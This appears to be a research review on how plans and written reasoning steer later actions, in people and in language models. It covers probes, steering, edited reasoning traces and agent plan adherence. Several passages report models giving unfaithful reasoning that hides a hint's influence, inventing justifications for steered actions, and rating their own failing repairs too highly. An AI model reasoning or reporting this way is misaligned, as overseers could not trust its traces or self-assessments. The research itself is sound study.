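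The number of opportunities to act probably matters too. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance* (2019) contrasts the gym result with research in which planning helped when people had only a limited number of chances to act. Someone who forgets to vote on election day can't vote the next day, so a plan that helps her remember can determine whether she votes. But a gym member who forgets on Thursday can go on Friday, and may end up going just as often. The flu trial fits this explanation, but Milkman and her co-workers didn't randomly choose which sites would offer several days, so those sites may have differed in other ways, such as size.

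### When plans get in the way

An if-then plan can start an action without a fresh decision, even when it would have been better to decide again. Bratman argued that people should normally keep to their intentions but sometimes reconsider them. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments, with 240 students in total, that tested whether people with an if-then plan still reconsider.

The students had to pick a card of the right colour as quickly as possible. One suitable card always appeared before the others, so choosing it was fastest, but it had an unpleasant consequence. Depending on the experiment, students heard a burst of noise, had to press the space bar repeatedly or lost money. The table shows how often they chose that card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

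| Consequence of choosing the early card | Students with only a goal | Students with an if-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 74% → 60% | 72% → 70% |
| Repeated key presses | 73% → 63% | 74% → 77% |
| Loss of money | 60% → 39% | 72% → 31% |

When the consequence was merely annoying, students with a plan kept choosing the card while the others gradually gave it up. When it cost money, students with a plan gave it up even more sharply than the others. Bieleke and colleagues conclude that plans make people persistent without making them inflexible. But the results for noise and key presses could also count as mild rigidity, depending on whether a slightly faster response was worth the annoyance. The students also met the same consequence many times, whereas someone who plans to take the 8:15 bus gets only one chance that morning to notice that a friend is offering her a lift.

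If-then plans can also distract people. Bieleke and colleagues cite evidence that people involuntarily attend to a cue they have planned for, even when this makes them worse at what they are doing.

If-then plans may also lead people to miss better opportunities that fall outside the plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, review research on which plans let people be both persistent and flexible. According to Silicon Canals' summary of that review, a plan may backfire when a similar situation calls for a different response, or when a chance to act arises in a situation the plan doesn't cover. Someone who has planned to run at six may not think of running when a meeting ends early at four. Gollwitzer and Sheeran also warn against plans that name only what to avoid. "If I see biscuits, then I won't eat them" can make a person more likely to eat them, so it may be safer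 to plan what to do instead.

A broader cue may avoid some of this rigidity. In a study that Bieleke and colleagues describe, 133 British office workers received a sheet for planning how to stay active. One version listed ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, and another listed only the general temptation not to exercise. Two months later, workers who had made if-then plans from either version reported more activity, while those who had only ticked relevant items reported less. The general version worked as well as the specific one. This result fits poorly with the theory, which implies that a vague cue should be harder to notice.

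People could instead make more plans to cover more situations, but each plan may then work less well. Among the children's studies, those that used more than one plan had effects about 0.14 smaller, though the difference could be due to chance. *The use and evaluation of self-regulation techniques can predict health goal attainment* found that, for people who wanted to be more active, the odds of success were about three times as high with one or two plans as with more. People who wanted to eat more fruit and vegetables tended to do better with more than two. Participants chose how many plans to make, however, and those who expected to struggle with exercise may have made more for that reason.

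## How does what a model has written steer what it writes next?

Unlike a person's if-then plan, which works through memory, a language model's plan can affect later actions only as text in the context window. The rule for producing each token is

*x*ₜ ~ *P*( · | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, the sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and the bar means "given". The tokens after the bar are all those in the window so far.

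A model generates each token based on the tokens in its context window. These include any plan it has written, so the plan can affect its next action, but we can't tell from this alone by how much. In an invented example, an agent with only a bug report in its window runs the tests first in 90% of runs, and adding "first reproduce the bug, then patch it" raises this to 96%. The plan's binding effect is then 6 percentage points, and the agent still goes against its plan in 4% of runs.

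Writing something down can also settle a matter that was open until then. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Suppose the software always takes the most probable token until the user asks for the number, so that every run is identical, and only then draws at random. Different runs can give different numbers, so no run had a number of its own until the model wrote one. From then on, the number is part of the input to everything the model writes.

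A model can still lean strongly towards one choice before it writes anything. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer as an assistant. They gave both models prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", each 50 times. The instruction-tuned model chose the same topic much more often. This tendency is common to all its runs, whereas a plan in the context window can differ from one run to the next.

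### The effect of a single word

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much one written answer changes the next in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions about chess, for example, included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Each question can be followed by any of the other five, which gives 30 ordered pairs for chess and 3,600 in all.

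In the main version, Armstrong instructed the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. He wrote the first answer for it, "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in another, and then asked the second question. The copies differed in only one token, so that token must have caused any difference in what came next.

Armstrong expressed the second answer as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". The *coupling* of two questions is the log-odds after a first "Yes" minus the log-odds after a first "No". Suppose a model says that chess is physically demanding with a probability of 80% after "Yes, chess is a sport" and 60% after "No". The coupling is

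ln(80/20) − ln(60/40) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98.

If the probabilities were 50% after "Yes" and 70% after "No", the coupling would be −0.85, and the first answer would have pushed the second in the opposite direction.

Log-odds are useful here because the models were often almost certain. In about two-thirds of the pairs put to instruction-tuned models, the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer when asked that question alone. A coupling of 1 could raise a 50% chance to 73%, but a 99% chance only to 99.6%. In 21 of the 22 models, the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points.

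In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a first "Yes" more often made a second "Yes" less likely. The two answers can still be consistent, since someone who has just called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the logic of the questions can't explain everything. With the same questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a positive coupling in 12% of pairs when it answered as a survey respondent and 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant.

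Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the models. As a model processes each token, it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. Armstrong subtracted the hidden state after "No" from the one after "Yes" and averaged the difference over many questions. The result is a single direction in which an earlier "Yes" shifts the hidden states, whatever the topic. Removing that direction from a range of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation) left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models. Answers on unrelated topics, such as chess and the honesty of politicians, therefore influence later answers through largely the same internal signal.

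In two of the models, however, removing the signal reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked in isolation, so the signal carries part of a general leaning towards "Yes" or "No" as well as a record of past answers.

The same signal can shift the model's answers to later questions in opposite directions. Armstrong moved the hidden states a fixed distance in the "Yes" direction and counted the questions for which this made "No" more likely.

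| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 43% |

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3 4B, the share was 96%. Instruction tuning raised the share in all three pairs of models, though three pairs is a small sample.

An earlier answer therefore steers later ones, though they don't always agree with it. How far this applies to plans is less certain, because the models were asked for judgments about the world rather than about what they would do, and they hadn't written the first answers themselves.

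### Free and forced writing

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had a model write the earlier text itself, and tested whether it matters if the model appears to have chosen what to write. They adapted the essay-writing test of dissonance theory. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about a topic in statistics, and then rated Putin as a leader. Its ratings moved a long way towards the position it had argued, even though the researchers told it to rely on its broad knowledge and not on the essay.

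Their second study used 900 conversations. In half of them, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, they told it what to write. The table gives the average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Told what to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
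| Statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the statistics essay, a pro-Putin essay raised the rating by 0.95 when GPT-4o had no choice about what to write and by 1.24 when it supposedly had one. An anti-Putin essay lowered the rating by 0.81 and 1.09, respectively. The shift without a choice was therefore about three-quarters as large as the shift with a supposed choice.

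Lehr and colleagues accept that ordinary text prediction could explain that part, because favourable text tends to lead to more favourable text. They argue that text prediction can't explain the rest, since the context window contained an essay whether or not the prompt had offered a choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, didn't explain the rest either. They conclude that GPT-4o mimics the human drive for consistency and has some functional analogue of a self, though not that it is conscious.

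They also compare the effects with those found in people, which are far smaller, but the comparison is misleading. An effect size divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. The responses in 150 conversations with one model will normally vary much less than those of 150 people, so the same difference produces a larger effect size.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model writes depends on its context window, so the window can't be a rival to some other explanation. Small changes of wording often alter a model's output in ways that people find odd, and offering a choice is one such change. They also repeated the first study three times, supplying the essay in the user's message in some conversations, and the ratings shifted whether or not the model had written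 the essay.

So an essay can sway a model that didn't write it. But the critics repeated only the study that didn't compare free and forced writing, and "sensitivity to wording" doesn't explain well why offering a choice should strengthen the shift in both directions. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they only ever claimed mimicry, and present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

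The choice effect is also hard to call humanlike, because the 39-laboratory replication found no such effect in people. GPT-4o's behavior was closer to textbook descriptions of people than to what those participants did. It may have learned the pattern from descriptions like these, but this is a guess.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

A model's own text could have a stronger influence than the same words from somebody else. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. They then gave it a chance to change its answer, usually after advice from a fictional second model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was still visible and in 32.5% when "xx" had replaced it. Gemma never changed a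 visible answer unless the advice contradicted it. Some of the changes to hidden answers came only from randomly sampling tokens a second time. But the effect of seeing the answer nearly vanished when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, so it didn't come only from having an answer on the page.

The same bias could matter when a coding agent checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write repairs for faulty software and rate how likely they were to be correct. When the model saw these repairs in a new conversation, as part of a user's message, a working repair had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated the repair in its next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response, mainly because it gave higher ratings to repairs that didn't work.

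The bias appeared only when the repair was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just generated the repair. Telling a model "you wrote this" was not enough to produce the bias. In Kumaran's experiment, by contrast, a statement about authorship made a large difference. Perhaps such a statement can remove the influence of a model's own text more easily than it can create that influence, though the two teams used different tasks.

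*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern with errors. Models often left mistakes in their own output that they corrected when the same mistakes came from outside, and the benchmark's measure of this gap averaged 64.5%. Adding "But" or "However" after a mistake made the models more likely to correct it, which suggests that they had been continuing the text as such text usually continues.

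*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested an obvious remedy, having the model review its work in a new conversation, and found no clear advantage over a single review in the original one. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code and writing that it had produced and to which Song had added 150 errors. Song scored the reviews by combining the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%. The difference between the first two scores could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over single reviews, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a set of unreliable records and averaging over repeated runs.

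G. and Lindsey partially explain why a model's own text affects it differently from other text. They had five instruction-tuned models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by each other. Every model was more confident about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. A base model showed no such difference. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, since artificially raising that signal made the model less confident about the next one. A model's own wording is unsurprising to it, so it may continue its own plan with more confidence than someone else's. However, the researchers used simple prompts, while an agent's context window mixes its own text with files and error messages.

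### Did you mean to say that?

If models treat their own text differently, they might also notice when someone has tampered with it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word. He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

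Lindsey next tried to fake the intention by repeating the test and adding the internal pattern for the forced word to the model's hidden states while it read the sentence, before the answer. The model accepted the word as intended more often and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Across 50 combinations of sentence and word, adding the pattern only after the answer had no similar effect. Whether the model accepted the word therefore depended partly on what its hidden states had represented before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

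The models' invented reasons resemble those of people in choice blindness experiments, who defended choosing photographs they had rejected. Those people mostly did not notice the swap, though, while the models usually denied intending the word unless Lindsey also altered their hidden states. A random word in answer to a simple question is probably easier to notice than one attractive face in place of another.

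G. and Lindsey obtained a similar result with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model answered "Think of a food" freely and was then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer. The researchers replaced its stored representation of the question with that of "Describe haggis". If its answer was about something other than haggis, the model tended to report that the answer had been inserted. The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the text with its earlier state only when asked who wrote it. G. and Lindsey call that earlier state an intention. But they had in effect given the model a different question, and it may simply have detected that the answer didn't fit the new question.

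Models can be badly wrong about where a change happened when they have no stored state to help them. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes software that replaces a word as the model writes it. In one case, the software turned every "the" into "cello" while a model was explaining how many letters the English alphabet has. The model correctly inferred that a word had been substituted, but attributed the substitution to the user's question.

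A model can also abandon inserted text without recognising it as foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected harmless preference questions, such as whether a model would choose independent or blockbuster games. They kept those the model answered consistently across seven rewordings, then inserted text favouring the other option into its reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in only 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never disowned its own text. When the question was more explicit, it disowned inserted reasoning in 95% of cases.

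Yet Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases when the text was in its reasoning. When the text was in an earlier turn, the model accepted the words as its own but went back on the stated preference in 28% of cases. It disowned the words but followed them anyway in only 4%. An unfamiliar style mainly made the model more likely to disown the text, while an unusual preference mainly made it more likely to return to its normal answer.

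Researchers who test the effect of a plan by writing one into an agent's context window face the same problem. If the agent departs from a plan it would never have written, the researchers learn little about how closely it follows its own plans.

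## Does a model's written reasoning cause its action?

Experiments that insert text into a context window show how a model responds to words that are already there. They don't show whether the model's own reasoning decides what it does. Suppose the repair agent writes a reasoning trace and then runs the software's tests. The trace could be related to that action in three ways:

- Writing the trace produced the decision. The model had no settled preference until it compared running the tests with opening the file.
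- The model was going to run the tests anyway, and the trace reported this and supplied reasons.
- The trace neither caused the action nor revealed it. For example, it argued for opening the file, and the agent ran the tests regardless.

A trace that only reports a decision can still predict the action very well. If the agent always takes the action stated in its trace, an engineer can read the trace and stop a harmful command before it runs. But rewriting the trace wouldn't change what the agent does, because the trace doesn't cause the action. The reasons in the trace may also be wrong, just as the shoppers were wrong when they said they chose their tights for the knit.

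Researchers use three main tests to tell these cases apart. They edit or delete the trace, look for the decision in the model's hidden states before the trace begins, and change those hidden states to see whether the action changes.

### Editing the trace

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) summarizes two early studies from 2023. Lanham and co-workers cut models' written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on it. Turpin and co-workers put misleading cues in the prompt, and found that models justified biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning.

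In other cases the trace has a lot of control. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested models that look at camera images, write some reasoning and then choose a driving command. When the researchers replaced the model's trace with an incorrect one and kept the images the same, its score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. (The score, called F1, falls when a model misses correct commands or gives wrong ones.)

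That control wasn't always useful. Lin and colleagues also trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards, and these did better than models that reasoned first. An explanation written after the action can't have caused it, even if the explanation is accurate. The two groups of models also differed in their training, so the order may not account for all of the improvement.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) examined how a trace's influence depends on the question. They took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, changed one step in each trace, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue.

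| Questions | Gemma's normal accuracy | Followed the false step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had altered numbers and operations in the maths traces but inserted false statements in the others. They therefore also tested false statements in school maths and altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems. The false statements misled the model in 6.5% of cases and the altered numbers in 64.5%, so the difficulty of the question mattered far more than the kind of change.

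A model that ignores a false step in its reasoning may still be using the rest of the trace. The question and the earlier steps remain in the context window, so the model could work out the answer from them.

Deleting a trace can also give a different result from falsifying it, because a model may not need the trace to reach its answer, yet a misleading trace can still change that answer. Cox and colleagues gave five small models questions with two possible answers, then replaced each trace with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When the researchers instead inserted a trace containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about whether a statement contained an anachronism.

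### Reading the decision before the trace begins

To look for a decision made before the reasoning, researchers record a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, then let the model reason and act. They train a linear probe to predict the action from the recorded states and test it on new cases. They usually measure the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case where the model acted higher than a random case where the model didn't. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

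Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied this method to an agent's decision about whether to call a tool. They tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, which include some that no available tool can handle. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning trace more than 80% of the time. The probe became less accurate about 5% of the way through the trace and then recovered, perhaps because the models were reconsidering the decision.

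Cox and colleagues found that a probe could often predict answers just as early. The table averages the results of their five models.

| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.00 | +1 point |
| Judging social behaviour | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Judging whether sentences about sports are plausible | 0.91 | +9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | +10 points |

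The probe did worse on the tasks where reasoning helped, as one would expect if the models worked out some of those answers while writing. Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception on anachronisms. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, so more than a tenth of its answers must have changed, yet the probe predicted the answers it gave after reasoning almost perfectly. A probe can therefore predict an answer early even when the model would have answered differently without reasoning.

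A probe can also succeed just by detecting what the request says. If a user asks for a song and the only tool adjusts the volume, someone reading only the prompt can guess that a competent model won't call the tool. The prompt is then a common cause of the hidden state and the action. A high score shows that the action was predictable, but the model may not yet have decided anything.

Sometimes the trace leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured option A, and looked for cases where the model switched to the hinted answer but its trace didn't mention the hint. A probe applied before any reasoning predicted these switches about as well as another model, GPT-5 nano, did after reading the whole trace. The traces lead up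 to the model's answer, so they help predict it, but they are a poor guide to whether the hint produced it.

### Changing the hidden state

If an early signal in the hidden state influences the action, changing the signal should change the action. Esakkiraja and colleagues found a direction, *v*, much as Armstrong did for "Yes" and "No", by comparing the average hidden states before the trace in cases with and without a tool call. While the model ran, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state *h*:

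*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. Researchers call this steering. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 cases in each test.

| Model and requests | Pushed away: stopped calling a tool | Pushed towards: started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
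| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Steering in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the changes weren't just the result of disturbing the model.

The traces often justified the decision that steering had produced. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally replied that it couldn't play songs. With steering, its trace still mentioned this problem but gave setting the volume to 100 as the right action. The researchers had two other models classify how such traces differed from those without steering. On When2Call, the two models agreed on 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B start calling a tool. In 53 of them, the trace contained invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in the other five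 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it.

The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its trace, so the steering may have changed the action by changing the trace. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that the decision comes first and the trace only justifies it. With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, compared with 26% to 62% with reasoning on. This supports an effect through the trace, because switching off reasoning should have made little difference if the decision had been final before the trace began. But the gap could also arise because a trace gives steering many more tokens to act on.

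Cox and colleagues found some evidence that steering can change a model's answer without acting through its written reasoning. They steered models towards wrong answers and found two common faults in the reasoning traces. Some traces contained a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others contained only true premises, but the model gave an answer that didn't follow from them. In those cases, the trace doesn't seem to have caused or revealed the answer.

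However, they also steered the model while it wrote the answer, and acknowledge that this may have pushed it directly towards a particular word. Steering in random directions at the same strength also changed a fair number of answers, though fewer. They had little success changing answers in the one reasoning model they tested.

### Decisions that form during the trace

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent, a decision as simple as whether to call a tool. A probe of the model's hidden states scored 0.664 before the model reasoned and 0.976 after it reasoned. The first score was hardly better than the 0.631 of a predictor that used only the text of the conversation.

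The kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, was easiest to read before the trace and became harder to read as the reasoning went on. The model may have identified what was missing from the conversation before it decided whether to speak.

For comparison, Mendi and Bent trained a copy of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe of this copy scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt. The contrast shows that a model can make this kind of decision by the end of the prompt. It doesn't show that the original model does so when its reasoning is switched off, because the copy had extra training.

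Without reasoning, the original model spoke on 98.9% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. But reasoning also made it stay silent on 57.9% of the occasions when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the trace mattered. Cutting traces short changed many decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model's usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning left decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content also had a modest effect of its own.

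Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that a model's plans were partly in place before it reasoned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid towards a goal, one square at a time, and the researchers trained a decoder to predict its next ten moves from its hidden states. The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time using hidden states from before the model's reasoning, and 66.5% using those from after it. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

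For longer sequences, the advantage reversed. The decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases before reasoning and in fewer cases afterwards, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model may have encoded a rough route at first, then encoded the next move more clearly and the later moves less clearly.

These figures probably understate what was in the hidden states. By the end of its trace the model gave nearly all the probability to a single move, but the decoder got the move wrong in a third of cases. The decoder may have missed as much before the trace. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the agent's moves with simple edits to its hidden states, so they don't know whether the plans they decoded caused the moves.

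Probes near the end of a trace can also mislead in the other direction, making a decision look more settled than it is. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its hidden states just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name in 96.6% of cases. A second probe, trained to find the final answer, succeeded in only 22.1%, close to chance. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with the second probe's accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

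Mendi and Bent's score of 0.976 may therefore partly reflect that the model was about to write its decision. But the pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions in its reasoning mode. There, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much better than the next candidate. Their objection also has less force against probes applied before the trace, because the model is then about to start its reasoning, not write its answer.

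### Does difficulty explain the difference?

The obvious explanation is that models can answer easy questions at once but have to work out the hard ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. At each stage of a reasoning trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and having another model read the trace so far.

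On the knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the reader could tell the answer. On the science questions, all three methods started much less accurate and improved gradually. The researchers also measured the mismatch between changes in the probe's accuracy and the reader's over the trace, with 0 meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on knowledge questions and 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so even on hard questions its answer could often be detected before its written reasoning revealed it.

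How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters on the same knowledge questions, and the answer was generally readable earlier in the reasoning of larger models. The smaller, less capable models needed more reasoning to reach it. As models improve, the written reasoning may therefore stop producing the decision on some tasks where it does now.

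Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer. On the questions they kept, where reasoning had made the model much more confident of its final answer, most of the increase usually came from a single sentence. On competition maths, gpt-oss-20b's biggest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next biggest.

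The timing of this jump depended mainly on the model family. On the same four sets of problems, Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. A single trace can therefore contain reasoning that produces the answer, followed by a long passage that has little effect on it.

To check this, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on harder maths problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers up to the jump, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. So changes to the later text can still affect the answer if they are extensive enough.

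In the later passages, the model often seems to doubt or recheck its answer, so it is hard to tell from the wording whether it is still deciding. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost only in traces where the probe's reading also shifted a lot. But their results were inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same point in the trace, so a model may write "wait" well after it has settled on an answer.

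A model can also stick to a wrong answer through a long reasoning trace. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Even when it could use about 4,000 tokens to reason, it recommended walking in at least 85% of the sampled runs under every version of the instructions. Judged by accuracy, the question was very hard for the model, yet reasoning rarely changed the answer. Reasoning did sometimes help, since nine of the ten correct answers came with it switched on.

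Jo also used a tool that answers questions about a model's hidden states. Just before the model gave its recommendation, the tool's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six that ended in "drive". That would fit a model that leans towards walking from the start and occasionally corrects itself late. But the sample is small, and the tool's accuracy depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to it.

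Perhaps reasoning changes a model's action less when the prompt alone strongly favours one answer, whether right or wrong. That would explain the car wash case, but it doesn't fit the group conversations. There, Qwen3-8B nearly always spoke when it couldn't reason, but with reasoning it usually stayed silent when it should. In both cases, comparing a model's actions with reasoning on and off is a better guide to the effect of reasoning than difficulty is, because the answers hardly changed in the car wash case but changed a great deal in the group conversations. The comparison can't show which part of the trace made the difference, or how much of the change came from the format alone.

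## Do language-model agents carry out the plans they write?

Most experiments on reasoning traces test a single decision, such as whether to call a tool. But a plan has to guide a series of actions, and the result of each action adds text to the context window that may distract the agent from the plan. An agent can easily follow "First reproduce the bug, then patch it" while the window holds little besides the bug report, but the plan may have less influence once the window also holds forty error messages and the contents of a dozen files.

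Some agents write their own plans, while others get a plan from the developer in their instructions. Only a plan that the agent wrote is a stated intention. Supplied plans are easier to test, though, because researchers can reword them or leave them out and see whether the agent acts differently. The results may not apply to plans that agents write themselves.

### Plans that agents write

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested plan adherence, or how closely an agent's actions match the steps of a plan and their order. Three models worked on four benchmarks: household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), real software bugs from GitHub (SWE-bench Verified), and tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena). Each model wrote a plan, which stayed in the context window while the model worked in the basic agent loop.

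A program then removed any lines of the plan that didn't describe an action and searched the agent's actions for the remaining steps. The agent passed only if it had carried out all the checkable steps in the order it had written them, though it could do other things in between.

| Plans carried out in full and in order | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
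| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Agents departed from more than half of their plans in ten of the twelve combinations. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, which excludes the lowest figure, Gemma's 12.1% on software faults.

The test is strict, since an agent that carries out six steps and misses the seventh fails it. Suppose an agent carries out each step with the same probability *p*, whatever happened to the other steps. It then completes a plan of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 carried out 39.2% of its plans with four or five steps. Taking 4.5 as the typical length,

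*p* = 0.392^(1/4.5) ≈ 0.81.

At that rate the agent should complete about 26% of plans with six or seven steps and 15% of plans with eight to ten. It actually completed 31% and 10%. An agent can therefore follow about four steps out of five and still fail to complete most of its plans.

The same arithmetic is far off on ALFWorld. Gemma carried out 49.6% of its four- and five-step plans, which predicts 36% for six- and seven-step plans, but it completed only 4.8% of those. Plan length was not randomly assigned, and models may write longer plans for harder tasks or pad them with steps that turn out to be unnecessary.

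Part of the decline with length may also come from the checking program. It may miss some steps that the agent did carry out, and a longer plan gives it more chances to do so. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with the program was weak (0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement with each other was hardly any better, at 0.35, so even people seem to find it difficult to tell whether an agent has done what a line of its plan describes.

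These rates don't measure how much the plans bind the agents either. Oota and colleagues also ran agents that wrote no plan, but compared only success rates, so it is unknown how often agents would have taken the same steps without writing a plan.

### Making the plan compulsory

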